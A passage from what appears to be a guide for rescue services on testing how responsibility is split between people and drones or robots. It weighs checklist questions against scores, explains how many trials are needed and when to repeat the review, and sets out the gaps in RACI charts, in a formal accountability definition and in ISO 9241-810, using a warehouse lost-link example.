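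#### Pass marks or scores

Every question should be a condition that the plan has to meet, and "don't know" should count as "no". Adding up the answers would hide serious faults. The original plan passes six of the twelve questions, and fixing everything except the workload would raise its score to eleven, but the operator would still be too busy to do the job. The totals in the maze simulation by Baber and colleagues have the same weakness.

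Scores are useful once several plans have passed and the service has to choose between them. The service can then compare how long each search takes, how many people it needs and how much time the holder has to spare.

Some answers need a numerical limit, which the service should set before the exercise so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. The service also needs to run enough trials. An operator who misses one lost link in four would still notice ten out of ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ is 0.056). To rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with the usual 95% confidence, the service would need 59 successes in a row (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). Several operators could share those trials if they were about equally good, but most services will have to accept weaker evidence for rare faults and rely more on redesign.

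#### Before buying, before the shift and on the day

The service should go through the questions three times, with less to decide each time.

| Stage | Questions that matter most | What the service can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying a machine | Outcome, decision point, information, support, organisation, record | The specification, including what the drone does without a link |
| When planning crews and procedures | All twelve, with exercises | Roles, rules, displays that the service controls, and bans |
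| On arrival | Duty holder, workload, handover | Who does what, and which modes the crew may use |

On arrival, the commander only checks whether the crew and the building match the assumptions in the plan. The plan should already say that the drone may not search without a link, in case the coordinator is on another call.

The service should repeat the full exercise when something an answer depends on changes. For project charts, NHS Education for Scotland's *RACI matrix* recommends a review when roles, scope, tasks, stakeholders or governance arrangements change. A robot team needs at least two more triggers. One is a software update, since a new version might make the drone turn back where the old one carried on. The other is a near miss, or an exercise in which people did something that was not in the plan.

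### What a RACI chart leaves out

Many organisations already use a RACI chart, a table with activities down the side and people or roles across the top. The letters mean responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. In the AAMC guide's version, one or more responsible people do the work. Exactly one person is accountable for each activity and must approve or veto the decision. Those consulted give their views beforehand, and those informed hear about the result.

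According to NHS Education for Scotland, the chart is quick to make, and its main strength may be the discussion that produces it. The chart also shows when nobody is assigned to an activity, which would have helped when the commander forgot to instruct the operator. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) notes that such tools lack a sophisticated scientific literature but still matter in practice because they let people express how they understand accountability.

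The letters in a RACI chart cause problems when applied to robots and drones. "Responsible" means performing the function, which a machine can do, but "accountable" has at least three meanings. AAMC defines it as the power to approve or veto (authority), NHS Education for Scotland as ensuring that the task is completed (responsibility), and *Designing Accountable Systems* as answering for an action or decision (answerability). The warehouse example shows that these can belong to different people. McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* makes a related complaint, that the chart leaves no clear decider and gives too many people a vote or a veto.

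Researchers have already applied the chart to AI agents that write software. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) sorted the views of four practitioners under the letters. The agent was responsible for a few tasks, could be consulted and had to be informed, but could never be accountable. A chart for the warehouse could follow the same rule and look perfectly sound:

| Activity | Thermal drone | Operator | Commander |
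|---|---|---|---|
| Search the bay for heat | R | A | I |

The row has one A and at least one R, so it passes the usual checks, yet it describes the plan in which the person under the dust dies. The chart doesn't show whether the link is working or what else the operator is doing. AAMC's guide advises asking whether anyone with many R's can stay on top of so much. That is close to the workload question, but it is based on the number of R's rather than on minutes, and the operator here has an A, not an R.

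A variant in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) would repair part of this. Its rows are scenarios instead of activities, and the people who fill it in consider the level of risk when they allocate responsibilities. The revised plan then needs two rows:

| Scenario | Thermal drone | Operator | Search coordinator | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for heat, link working | R | A | I | I |
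| Search for heat, link lost | R | I | A | I |

This is a good way to record an assignment that has passed the twelve questions, because a crew can read it in seconds. It does not show whether the coordinator has the images, time or permission that the letter A requires.

Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, build two of those conditions into a version of RACI for machines such as robots and drones. A person or company is responsible for a component only if it knows about the component and has some action that could correct it:

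responsible(c) = p ⇔ p ∈ informed(c) ∧ (p, c) ∈ dom(correctionAction)

Here c is the component and p the person or company. The right-hand side requires that p be among those informed about c and that at least one corrective action exist for that pair. The formula doesn't include time. If it described the present moment, nobody would be responsible for the drone while its link is down, which would expose the gap. Instead, a single recorded observation is enough to make someone informed, so an operator who received one message before the link failed would still count as informed. The worked example, based on the fatal Uber crash, likewise assumes that the safety driver could always intervene.

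### What ISO 9241-810 leaves open

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), a 51-page technical report, is part 810 of the international standard series of the same name and covers robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems. The European standards body adopted it unchanged as CEN's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2022). The report's readers include designers, engineers and people who buy or commission such systems.

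It sorts the issues into six categories: effects on a person, interaction between people and the system, interaction between several systems, organisational issues, social and ethical issues, and effects that emerge across society. This breadth would help a rescue service before it buys anything. The introduction also covers the lost link in general terms, with a question about what safe state people can fall back on when their interaction with a system fails. One case study in the annexes is about first responders who treat a casualty and take them to hospital.

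The report's stated focus is "breadth not depth, and issues not answers", and it leaves solutions to future standards. It therefore has no questions that a particular plan could fail, and no remedy for a failure. Its table of contents mentions function allocation only in the heading "Dynamic function allocation between humans, machines?", which is in an annex on changes that ergonomics standards need. No heading mentions responsibility.

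A service could use the report to add to its list of decision points and organisational duties, then record the result in a RACI chart. Neither the report nor the chart would have shown that the operator had no attention to spare for the drone. Legal requirements, such as the rules on who may act as remote pilot, still apply to any assignment the questions allow.
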